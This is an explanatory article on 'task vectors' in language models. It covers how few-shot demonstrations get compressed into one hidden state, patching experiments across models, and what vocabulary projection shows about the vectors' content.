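# Task vectors: where language models compress examples into a task

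## What does a language model do with examples in its prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task that it infers from its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). The prompt often contains only examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow", even though the prompt doesn't state that the task is about colour. This example comes from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), which reports that many simple tasks can each be captured by a single vector from inside the model, called a task vector. Copying this vector into the model as it processes a prompt without examples makes it perform the task. Researchers have since disagreed about what such vectors contain and where in the model the task is inferred.

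Each input-output pair in the prompt, such as "Apple → Red" or "Lime → Green", is a demonstration. "Corn" is the query, the new input for which the model must produce an output. The arrow is a separator token; other prompts use a colon or the word "is". A prompt with demonstrations is a few-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only the query, here "Corn →", which a model could reasonably continue with "Maize" or "Popcorn".

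### From text to hidden states

The models in this research are almost all decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, according to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023). The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the version of GPT-2 studied in that paper has 48. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

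A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it. Writing $x_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the update is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention component and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Unrolled over all the layers, a hidden state is the token's embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have added up to that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Information stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative.

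The sum also explains why a single hidden state is hard to interpret. At the last arrow of the running prompt, one vector may encode that the token is an arrow, that "Corn" came just before it, what kind of answer the demonstrations call for, and a tentative guess at "Yellow". According to Elhage and colleagues, these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to store different information in different directions. Newer models use somewhat different components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the variants of attention and of the MLP in Llama 3, for example. But each component still adds its output to the same running sum, so experiments designed for the models of 2022 and 2023 work on current ones with little change.

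### How information gets from one token to another

The MLP works on each token's hidden state separately. Attention is the component that connects tokens. Every attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes, for token $i$, a set of weights over token $i$ itself and all the tokens before it. The weights sum to one. The head's output is a weighted sum of the transformed hidden states at those positions:

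$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{OV}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector for token $i$ with a "key" vector for each token $j$. This "query" is unrelated to the query of a few-shot prompt.

Elhage and colleagues show why attention matters by describing a model without it. A model consisting of just an embedding and an output layer can predict the next token only from the current one, which at the end of the running prompt is an arrow. In the standard design, any information about apples, limes or corn in the last arrow's hidden state must therefore have arrived through attention heads. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data flow in applications built on language models, points out, however, that hybrid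 models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions. The Gemma 3 models that Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* do rely on attention, but some of their layers are local and attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states at "Red" therefore can't contain information from "Lime", which comes later. The states at "Corn" can contain information from both demonstrations, and those at the last arrow can contain information from the whole prompt.

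Depth also limits what a head can read. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a head in layer 3 can use other tokens' hidden states only as they stand at that depth. Suppose the hidden state at "Green" doesn't encode "the output is the input's colour" until layer 12. A head at layer 8 of the last arrow can't read that result. Either a later layer reads it, or the earlier layers of the last arrow have to work it out again from less processed information. So any claim about the token at which the model infers the task is also partly a claim about layers.

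After the final layer, the output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model makes a prediction this way at every position. At the second arrow, for example, it predicts what follows "Lime" from a single demonstration. Only the prediction at the last separator token determines how the model continues the prompt, so most experiments on task vectors begin there.

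### Compare each time, or summarize first

The architecture allows the model to arrive at "Yellow" in two ways. It could process "Corn" while using "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" directly, and get the answer by comparing them. Or it could first condense the examples into a representation of the task, roughly "give the colour", and then apply that to "Corn" without using the examples again. Researchers call the two steps of the second method task recognition and task execution.

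Hendel and colleagues put the contrast in the terms of learning theory. Let $S$ stand for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the whole model. The output is $T([S, x])$, and in general this could be any function of the two together. It could be a nearest-neighbour method, which keeps all its training examples and, for each new input, looks up the most similar one. The summary account makes a much stronger claim:

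$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The part $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ without using the query, and the part $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations. A linear classifier works this way, since it no longer needs the training data once training has set its coefficients. A transformer does not guarantee this separation, because the last arrow can attend to both the demonstrations and the query at every layer.

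Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models made only of attention can predict a token by comparing the current token with earlier text, without summarizing a task. When a sequence such as A B C A B reaches its second B, the model predicts C using two attention heads. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. The second, called an induction head, searches from the second B for a position with that information, finds C and raises its probability.

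This kind of search would work if the query repeated an earlier input, but it cannot supply "Yellow", which is not in the prompt. The simplest nearest-neighbour lookup also fails, because it would return "Red" or "Green". These failures do not establish the summary account, because attention heads might carry over the relation between "Lime" and "Green" rather than the word "Green", and only once "Corn" is available for comparison.

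The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the model forms a summary, some hidden state should stay much the same whatever the query is, and the model should no longer need the demonstrations past a certain layer. If the model compares the query with the demonstrations, no hidden state formed without the real query should be enough, and cutting off access to the demonstrations should hurt performance until the comparison is finished. A model could also do some of each, depending on the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still describes the summary hypothesis in its original form, in which the model first computes a representation of the task and then applies it to the query.

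### Tools for looking inside

Patching means overwriting a hidden state in one run of the model with a hidden state recorded in another run, then letting the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output changes, the overwritten state had a causal effect on it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which moving one component's output between runs changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues caution that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, so a patch with no effect does not prove that the state was unused.

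Blocking attention means setting chosen attention weights to zero, so that one token can no longer receive information directly from another at those layers. Geva and colleagues used it on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They blocked the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of a few layers at a time. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking shows at which layers the information moves between tokens, while patching finds a state that carries it. However, blocking removes only the direct route, so information can still pass through a third token.

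The other two tools observe the model without interfering. Vocabulary projection passes a hidden state from an intermediate layer through the model's output layer and lists the most probable tokens. Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-2's hidden state for "Iron Man" at layer 40 and obtained "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger", among others. However, intermediate states may not be in the format that the output layer expects, as Barez and colleagues note, so an unreadable list does not show that a state contains no useful information.

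Task identity decoding means training a simple classifier to tell from a hidden state which task the prompt shows. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each combination of layer and token to distinguish 14 tasks, then tested it on the held-out quarter of the hidden states. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. High accuracy proves that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it, a limit that Barez and colleagues stress for such classifiers in general. Li and colleagues therefore compare the decoding results with patching results from the same models, which may disagree with them.

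A fifth measure, the saliency score, gives a rough map of where information flows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, compute it for each layer by multiplying every attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$I_\ell(i,j) = \Big| \sum_{h} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha^{h}_{ij}} \Big|$$

Here $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (how badly the model predicts the correct answer). The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. A large weight on a token that doesn't affect the answer therefore scores low, which is the advantage over reading attention weights directly. The score $I_\ell(i,j)$ represents the flow from token $j$ to token $i$.

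Wang and colleagues applied the score to GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. In the early layers, the strongest flow ran from the text of each demonstration into its label word (such as "Positive"). In the later layers, it ran from the label words to the last token. They treated this pattern as a hypothesis and tested it by blocking attention. The test was needed because the score is only a first-order estimate. Gradients can also be close to zero where an input matters a great deal, which Ferrando and colleagues list among the known faults of gradient-based methods.

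### Two meanings of "task vector"

The term "task vector" predates its use in work on in-context learning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) defines a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. It is a direction in weight space. Adding it to the original model improves performance on the task, and subtracting it reduces performance, which is sometimes the goal. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

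Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name "task vector" from work on model weights, noting that their own vectors lie in the space of activations but have a similar motivation. A weight-space task vector has one entry for every weight of the model, requires training, and changes the model for all later inputs. An in-context learning task vector is one hidden state, usually from the last separator token in a middle layer. It arises while the model processes a single prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Both senses are still in use, and *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) uses the weight-space one.

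Function vectors are more similar to task vectors. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) build one by averaging the outputs of a few selected attention heads over many few-shot prompts for a task and summing the averages. They then add the result to a hidden state in another prompt. In GPT-J, they used 10 of the model's 448 heads. A task vector is the entire hidden state, including anything unrelated to the task, and it replaces the state in the new prompt instead of being added to it. When Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with function vectors in place of task vectors, they got consistent results.

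## How is a task vector taken from one prompt and used in another?

The equation $T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$ does not specify which part of the model would be $\mathcal{A}$ and which would be $f$. Hendel and colleagues took one token, the last arrow, and split its layers at some layer $L$. In their proposal, the first $L$ layers compute the task vector $\theta$, which is the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. The remaining layers combine $\theta$ with the query to produce the answer. Both parts come from the original model without extra training, so $L$ is the only thing to choose.

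An ordinary few-shot run can't confirm this division, because the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt at every layer. The vector $\theta$ may already contain part of the answer, and the later layers may get the task from the demonstrations without using $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues therefore use two runs of the model, one without the real query and one without the demonstrations.

### Two runs and a patch

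The first run contains the demonstrations and a dummy query, which is a different input from the one the model will have to answer. In the running example, the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". The last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ becomes the task vector. Because "Corn" doesn't appear in this prompt, the vector can't contain anything about corn. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking attention to the query instead, but this performed poorly. A likely reason, which they did not test, is that an arrow with no visible input before it is unlike anything in the model's training data.

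The prompt in the second run is only "Corn →", and the saved vector replaces the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$. If the output is "Yellow", the task must have come from the saved vector, since nothing else in this run depends on the demonstrations. The second token doesn't have to be an arrow, because the patch overwrites its hidden state.

This setup also keeps information from the demonstrations out of the hidden states at "Corn". Everything the model has inferred from the demonstrations has to fit into one vector, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B.

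To choose $L$, Hendel and colleagues repeated the procedure at different layers and kept the layer with the highest accuracy on a development set, a batch of examples reserved for such choices. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, even though LLaMA 30B has 60 layers and GPT-J only 28.

The summary account would explain a peak in the middle layers. In earlier layers, the arrow's hidden state doesn't yet contain enough information from the demonstrations. Late patches do worse in the sweep, possibly because the hidden state has already shifted towards the answer to the dummy query ("Purple"), or because few layers remain to work out the colour of corn. The sweep can't separate these two causes.

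### A worked example on Llama 2

*Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs*, a blog post that applies the method to Llama 2, gives the exact prompts for a country-capital example. Given the prompt "France ->" and no intervention, the model continues with "Italy", which is reasonable because the prompt could be the start of a list of countries.

The vector comes from the prompt "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->", which the model correctly completes with "Tallinn". "Estonia" is the dummy query. The post's author saved the last token's hidden state at layer 14 and patched it into the last token of "France ->" at the same layer. The author chose layer 14 based on Hendel and colleagues' results and a few trials. The patch changed the output from "Italy" to "Paris".

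The answer "Paris" combines the task of naming a capital, which came from the first prompt, with "France", which came from the second. If the vector had mainly carried the answer to its own prompt, the patched model would have output "Tallinn". If the vector had carried no task, the model would still have output "Italy". The patch worked even though the vector moved from position 13 in one prompt to position 2 in the other.

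The post's second example reverses a sequence of digits. The prompt "4 5 6 to 6" normally continues with "7 8". After a patch from "1 2 3 to 3 2 1, 5 6 7 to 7", it continues with "5 4". Both prompts end in a space, so the vector comes from the space after the first digit of a half-written answer rather than from a separator token. One patch seems to have produced two correct digits, though the second is weaker evidence because the visible text "6 5" already counts down once the model has written "5". Both examples are single runs, so they illustrate the procedure but can't establish how often it works.

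### Results on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models released between 2021 and 2023: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. They used 18 tasks with single-token answers. Six are simple operations on letters, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. Four are translation tasks, four are linguistic (plurals, antonyms and two verb forms), and four require factual knowledge, such as the capital of a country or a person's native language.

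For each model and task, the experiment compared the query alone, the query with the patched task vector, and the ordinary few-shot prompt. The patched models kept around 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. With the query alone, the models reached only 10–20%. The choice of demonstrations and dummy query made little difference to the vectors, which form a separate cluster for each task.

The following scores are for LLaMA 13B. The last row averages the scores for all 18 tasks.

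| Task | Example | Query alone | Task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in list | a,b,c → a | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next letter | a → b | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Present to past | go → went | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| To uppercase | a → A | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | France → Paris | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Last in list | a,b,c → c | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | bonjour → hello | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
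| Previous letter | b → a | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Average of 18 tasks | | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

LLaMA 13B often repeats the first letter of a list even with no demonstrations, so a perfect score on that task is weak evidence of the vector's effect. The uppercase and past-tense tasks are stronger evidence, because accuracy rises from near zero to nearly perfect. The patched score on the previous-letter task is low partly because the model isn't good at that task.

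On the next-letter task, the patched model did better than the few-shot model. The same happened with GPT-J (1.00 against 0.86) and Pythia 12B (0.96 against 0.76). The vector can't contain more information about the task than the prompt it came from, so in these cases the demonstrations must hurt performance as well as help it in an ordinary run, perhaps by making the model more likely to answer with letters that appear in them.

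How well the patch worked for translation out of English depended on the model. On English to Spanish, LLaMA 30B scored 0.74 with the patch and 0.78 with demonstrations, while Pythia 2.8B scored 0.26 with the patch and 0.76 with demonstrations. So even in the original study, a model that could infer a task from its prompt could not always perform it as well from a single vector.

### When the demonstrations stay in the prompt

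In the patched run, the model can get the task only from the vector. In an ordinary few-shot run, the later layers might get it directly from the demonstrations and use the vector only when the demonstrations are missing.

Hendel and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that have the same inputs but different outputs. For example, the correct output for "a" is "b" in the next-letter task and "A" in the uppercase task. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and overwrote the last arrow's hidden state with a vector for the other, so that the vector conflicted with the demonstrations.

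| Task A, in the demonstrations | Task B, in the injected vector | Accuracy on A without the vector | Accuracy on B with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last in list | First in list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In most cases, the model performed the task in the vector and ignored the one in the demonstrations. The clearest result came from the verb pair, where the model saw examples like "go → went" but still produced forms like "going" 95% of the time. If the later layers normally took the task directly from the demonstrations, overwriting one hidden state shouldn't have had this effect.

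The two lower scores suggest that the demonstrations kept some influence. When Hendel and colleagues patched the first-in-list vector into a prompt without demonstrations, six of the seven models scored 0.96 or higher. With conflicting demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on that task was 0.78. They mention interference from the demonstrations as one possible cause, and the accuracy lost through patching itself as another. Knowing how many of the wrong answers were correct for task A would help, but the published results give only the accuracy on task B.

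The experiment also leaves open the larger question of whether the model has a second route to task A, because the patch both removes the arrow's information about task A and adds information about task B. Heads in later layers use the arrow's hidden state to compute where it attends, so an arrow that holds the gerund vector may no longer attend to the demonstrations as an arrow without any task would. The injected vector can therefore dominate the output even if a second route exists and would have worked had the patch only removed the information about task A.

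### A vector that suffices and a vector the model needs

A task vector is sufficient if inserting it into a prompt without demonstrations makes the model perform the task, and necessary if removing it from a few-shot run makes the model fail. Neither implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that testing them requires patching in opposite directions. Denoising copies a state from a working run into a failing one to test whether that state is sufficient. Noising copies a state from a failing run into a working one to test whether the state it replaces is necessary.

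The original task-vector experiment is a denoising experiment. The reverse experiment would take the arrow's hidden state from a prompt with no usable demonstrations and patch it into "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" at layer $L$. If the model could no longer answer "Yellow", that would show it needs the information the patch removed. If it still answered correctly, the later layers must have recovered the task from elsewhere. The conflict experiment also patches into a few-shot run, but its injected state contains a rival task, so it can't show what the model would do with no task at that position.

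A made-up calculation shows how a task vector can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the model names the colour whenever its total evidence for the colour task is above 1. The evidence comes from two sources, the hidden state at the last arrow (the task vector) and later attention to the demonstrations, and each contributes 2. In a prompt without demonstrations, the total is 0, and patching in the vector raises it to 2, so the vector is sufficient. In a few-shot prompt, the total is 4, and deleting the vector lowers it to 2, which is still above 1, so the vector isn't necessary.

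*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a general version of this argument for a simplified model. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be what component $i$ carries on prompt $x$, and let $\beta_i$ be the strength of its effect on the output. Patching from a donor prompt $x_A$ into a receiver prompt $x_B$ has an effect governed by

$$\beta_i \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B),$$

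whereas removing the component from the receiver has an effect governed by $\beta_i\, \alpha_i(x_B)$. The first quantity depends on the difference between two prompts and the second on what the component carries in one of them, so neither sets a limit on the other without further assumptions. If several components each carry enough to change the answer, any one of them will pass the patching test, however many others there are.

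This kind of redundancy does occur in language models, where backup components can compensate for a disabled one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a component patched at a late layer has already received the results of all earlier layers. A successful patch at layer 14 therefore shows that the task information has reached the last arrow by then, but not at which token or layer the model worked out the task.

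A successful patch is also less specific to the task than the name "task vector" suggests, because patching is sensitive to any difference between two prompts that affects the output. The prompt "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->" demonstrates the capital task and also shows that a one-word answer follows the arrow, whereas "France ->" does neither. The hidden state taken from the first prompt may carry both the task and the answer format.

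Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply similar reasoning to interpretability research as a whole. In their example, changing a hidden state changes how often a model refuses requests. Researchers can conclude from this that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. By this standard, Hendel and colleagues established that one hidden state is enough to make seven models perform most of 18 simple tasks. Finding out whether this is true of other models and tasks requires separate experiments.

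### Large differences between models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran such experiments on a much wider range of models. They studied task vectors as a steering method, which controls a model's output by changing its hidden states. Their paper covers 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The main task-vector tests cover 29 of these, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, because software changes prevented the team from including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

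The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. For each combination of model and task, they built a vector from a prompt with five demonstrations, tried patching it in at each layer, and kept the best layer's result. They compared that result with the model's accuracy when its prompt contained five demonstrations. They did the same for function vectors, once with default settings and once after also searching for the best number of attention heads and vector strength.

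The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which each method exceeded a given share of five-shot accuracy.

| Share of five-shot accuracy | Task vectors | Function vectors, default | Function vectors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 47% | 76% |
| 75% | 54% | 37% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 20% | 52% |
| 100% | 16% | 12% | 28% |

In almost a third of the combinations, then, the best task vector at the best layer recovered less than half of what the demonstrations achieved. Hendel and colleagues' figure of 80–90% of few-shot accuracy is an average over tasks, which can stay high while some tasks fail badly. It is fairer to count tasks in their results too. LLaMA 13B kept at least three quarters of its few-shot accuracy on 17 of the 18 tasks, and Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, did so on 15. Only 54% of combinations in the larger study did so, which means the gap isn't just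 an effect of averaging.

The choice of tasks probably explains some of the difference. Eight of the 11 tasks in the larger study are translation tasks, half of them from English, and Pythia 2.8B already struggled with those in the original experiments. Only four of Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks involve translation, and six are letter operations, on which the patch often scored close to 1.

Results also depend on the model. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, and most of the failures were in smaller models. Models further trained to follow instructions did worse than their base versions with task vectors, but better on average with function vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, types of attention and several other properties, and found no pattern that explained the failures.

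They also found that how well task vectors work depends heavily on the choice of layer. Many models scored high at their best layer but low on average across all layers. An experimenter who uses the same layer number in different models may therefore conclude that the method has failed when it would have worked a few layers away.

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind these steering methods are flawed. That conclusion is fair for steering, since a user needs a method that works on their particular model. The results are weaker evidence about whether models summarize their demonstrations, because a failed patch shows only that one hidden state wasn't enough. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of two components that must both be present before a third can produce the right output. Patching in either one alone has no effect, even though the model uses both. A model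 could similarly store its summary across two tokens or several layers, and a patch to a single hidden state would miss it.

How much patching recovers may also depend on the kind of task. *Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?* (2026), a small replication, tested models from the newer Gemma 3 family with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. Patching recovered 74–115% on natural-language tasks but only 15–28% on algorithmic ones.

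### Comparing probabilities as well as answers

Accuracy is a coarse measure of whether a vector can replace the demonstrations. Suppose a few-shot model assigns 95% probability to the correct label, "positive", for a film review, while the patched model assigns it only 55%. Both answers count as correct, even though the patched model is close to guessing.

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the full set of probabilities. With $Z$ for the demonstrations and $f(Z)$ for the vector that a method extracts from them, their measure is

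$$d_{\text{NTP}}(f; Z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, Z) \,\|\, P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, f(Z)) \big) \Big]$$

Here $P_{\text{icl}}$ contains the probabilities that the few-shot model assigns to the possible labels, and $P_{\text{tv}}$ contains those of the model with the vector. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The measure averages this divergence over queries. For the film review, the divergence is about 0.41, even though the two models agree on the label. Computing the measure doesn't require correct answers, since it only compares the two sets of probabilities.

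They tested $d_{\text{NTP}}$ on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with four text classification datasets and four ways of extracting vectors, including Hendel and colleagues' method. They ran each combination 20 times with different demonstrations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the probabilities were closer to those of the few-shot model. Most of the correlations between accuracy and $d_{\text{NTP}}$ were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

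Kwon and colleagues also measured accuracy on eight classification datasets, with 30 demonstrations per prompt and a layer chosen for each task. The next table gives the averages for Hendel and colleagues' method. The last two columns are calculated from the other three and show the patched accuracy as a share of few-shot accuracy, and how much of the accuracy gap between the query alone and the few-shot prompt the vector closed.

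| Model | Query alone | Task vector | Few-shot | Share of few-shot accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 65.8% | 75.9% | 87% | 35% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 69.4% | 83.0% | 84% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 70.8% | 82.7% | 86% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 68.9% | 84.7% | 81% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 75.5% | 85.8% | 88% | 36% |

The vector closed only 35–43% of the gap between accuracy on the query alone and few-shot accuracy. It closed about 90% in Hendel and colleagues' 2023 experiments on LLaMA 13B, where the query alone gave an accuracy of 0.15. Every model here kept between 81% and 88% of its few-shot accuracy, almost exactly the range they reported. Much of that accuracy would be there without the vector, because a model choosing between "positive" and "negative" is right about half the time by guessing.

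The averages again combine very different results across tasks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the vector raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 54.8% to 93.8%, nearly the 94.4% the model reached with demonstrations. On Subj, where the model must tell subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy rose only from 48.8% to 55.0%, compared with 89.7% with demonstrations.

Adding demonstrations didn't improve accuracy with the task vector. When Kwon and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 10 to 50, the few-shot accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 81.8% to 85.0%, but its accuracy with the vector stayed at about 70%. The method's attraction is its speed, since the model took about 0.024 seconds per query with the vector, compared with 0.224 seconds when it processed 30 demonstrations.

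To get closer to the few-shot probabilities, Kwon and colleagues designed a vector that changes with the query. They ran the model on 256 queries with and without the demonstrations and recorded the final-layer hidden state each time. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two states from the state without demonstrations. For a new query, they add $W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ to the model's final hidden state $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$. This raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 75.5%, compared with 70.8% for the original method. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) instead trains the vector directly. Both approaches require fitting or training, whereas the original method takes the vector from a single run of an unmodified model. For Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ has almost 17 million entries, so it is not a compact summary of the demonstrations.

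As a check, Kwon and colleagues replaced the matrix with a fixed vector, the average difference that the demonstrations made to the final hidden state. Accuracy fell to 55.7%, lower than with no vector. They conclude that a fixed vector can't capture an effect that varies from query to query. That is true at the final layer, where only the output layer remains, so adding a fixed vector shifts the scores for "positive" and "negative" in much the same way for every review. Hendel and colleagues' vector is also fixed, but it is inserted in the middle of the model, so later layers can still combine it with the query.

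## What information does the vector hold?

Patching shows what a task vector does in a new prompt, but not how its thousands of numbers represent the task. The vector for naming capitals might contain something close to the word "capital", which researchers could read with the right tool. Or it might be a point in a space of possible tasks, in a format that only the model's later layers can use.

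### A readable label

Hendel and colleagues mapped 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B with t-SNE, a method designed to flatten high-dimensional points while keeping neighbours together. The vectors formed one cluster for each task, and tasks of the same category lay close to each other. Because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, the distances between the original vectors are better evidence, and these were also smaller within a task than between tasks.

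The clusters don't show what the vectors of one task have in common. Prompts about capitals are full of countries and cities, so their vectors could cluster by subject rather than by rule. The verb tasks are some evidence against this, since present-to-past and present-to-gerund start from the same verbs and still form separate clusters. But the outputs in their demonstrations have different endings, which could also explain the separation.

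Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary shows its content more directly, as a list of the most probable tokens. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, "English" ranks ninth and "translate" sixteenth, although neither word appeared in the prompt. For the previous-letter task, "alphabet" and "preceding" rank fourth and fifth. These words look like labels for the tasks, but the translation list opens with "Mason", "gram", "immer" and "Santi", and a reader who already knows the task can easily pick out the words that fit.

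The labels are mostly absent in the other two models whose task vectors Hendel and colleagues projected. The table shows the first few tokens for two tasks alongside each model's accuracy.

| Task and model | First tokens in the projection | Accuracy with task vector | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, LLaMA 13B | Mason, gram, immer, Santi | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| French to English, Pythia 12B | in, and, m, d | 0.68 | 0.80 |
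| French to English, GPT-J | other, name, the, true | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital, LLaMA 13B | Paris, its, capital, central | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital, Pythia 12B | the, in, a, C | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Country to capital, GPT-J | London, Paris, New, West | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The translation vector recovered a larger share of few-shot accuracy in Pythia and GPT-J, whose lists show no label, than in LLaMA 13B, whose list includes "English" and "translate". For capitals, the reverse was true. A readable label is therefore a poor guide to how well a vector works. GPT-J's vectors also seem to hold a different kind of content, since their lists show typical answers to the task, such as "London" and "Paris" for capitals or "getting" and "storing" for gerunds, rather than its name.

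Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for answers of this kind in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf took the average hidden state at the last token of prompts with demonstrations, subtracted the average for prompts without demonstrations, and added the difference to the hidden state in new prompts. Nadaf calls these differences function vectors, although Todd and colleagues build theirs from the outputs of selected attention heads.

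Several of these vectors steered the models to over 90% accuracy on past tenses, plurals and English-to-Spanish translation. But their top 50 projected tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", and only about 0.3–3.5% of the tokens matched any correct answer. The vector for giving a word's first letter was a partial exception. In the base version of Llama, about 82% of its tokens were single characters, though not the correct ones.

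These results count against the idea that the vector is a list of likely answers. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it contains a label for the task, because the test would count a token such as "capital" as a miss. The prompts also name the task, as in "The capital of France is", so both averages would contain the label, and subtracting one from the other could remove it. Hendel and colleagues' vectors are whole hidden states from prompts that never name the task, so a label is more likely to appear in them.

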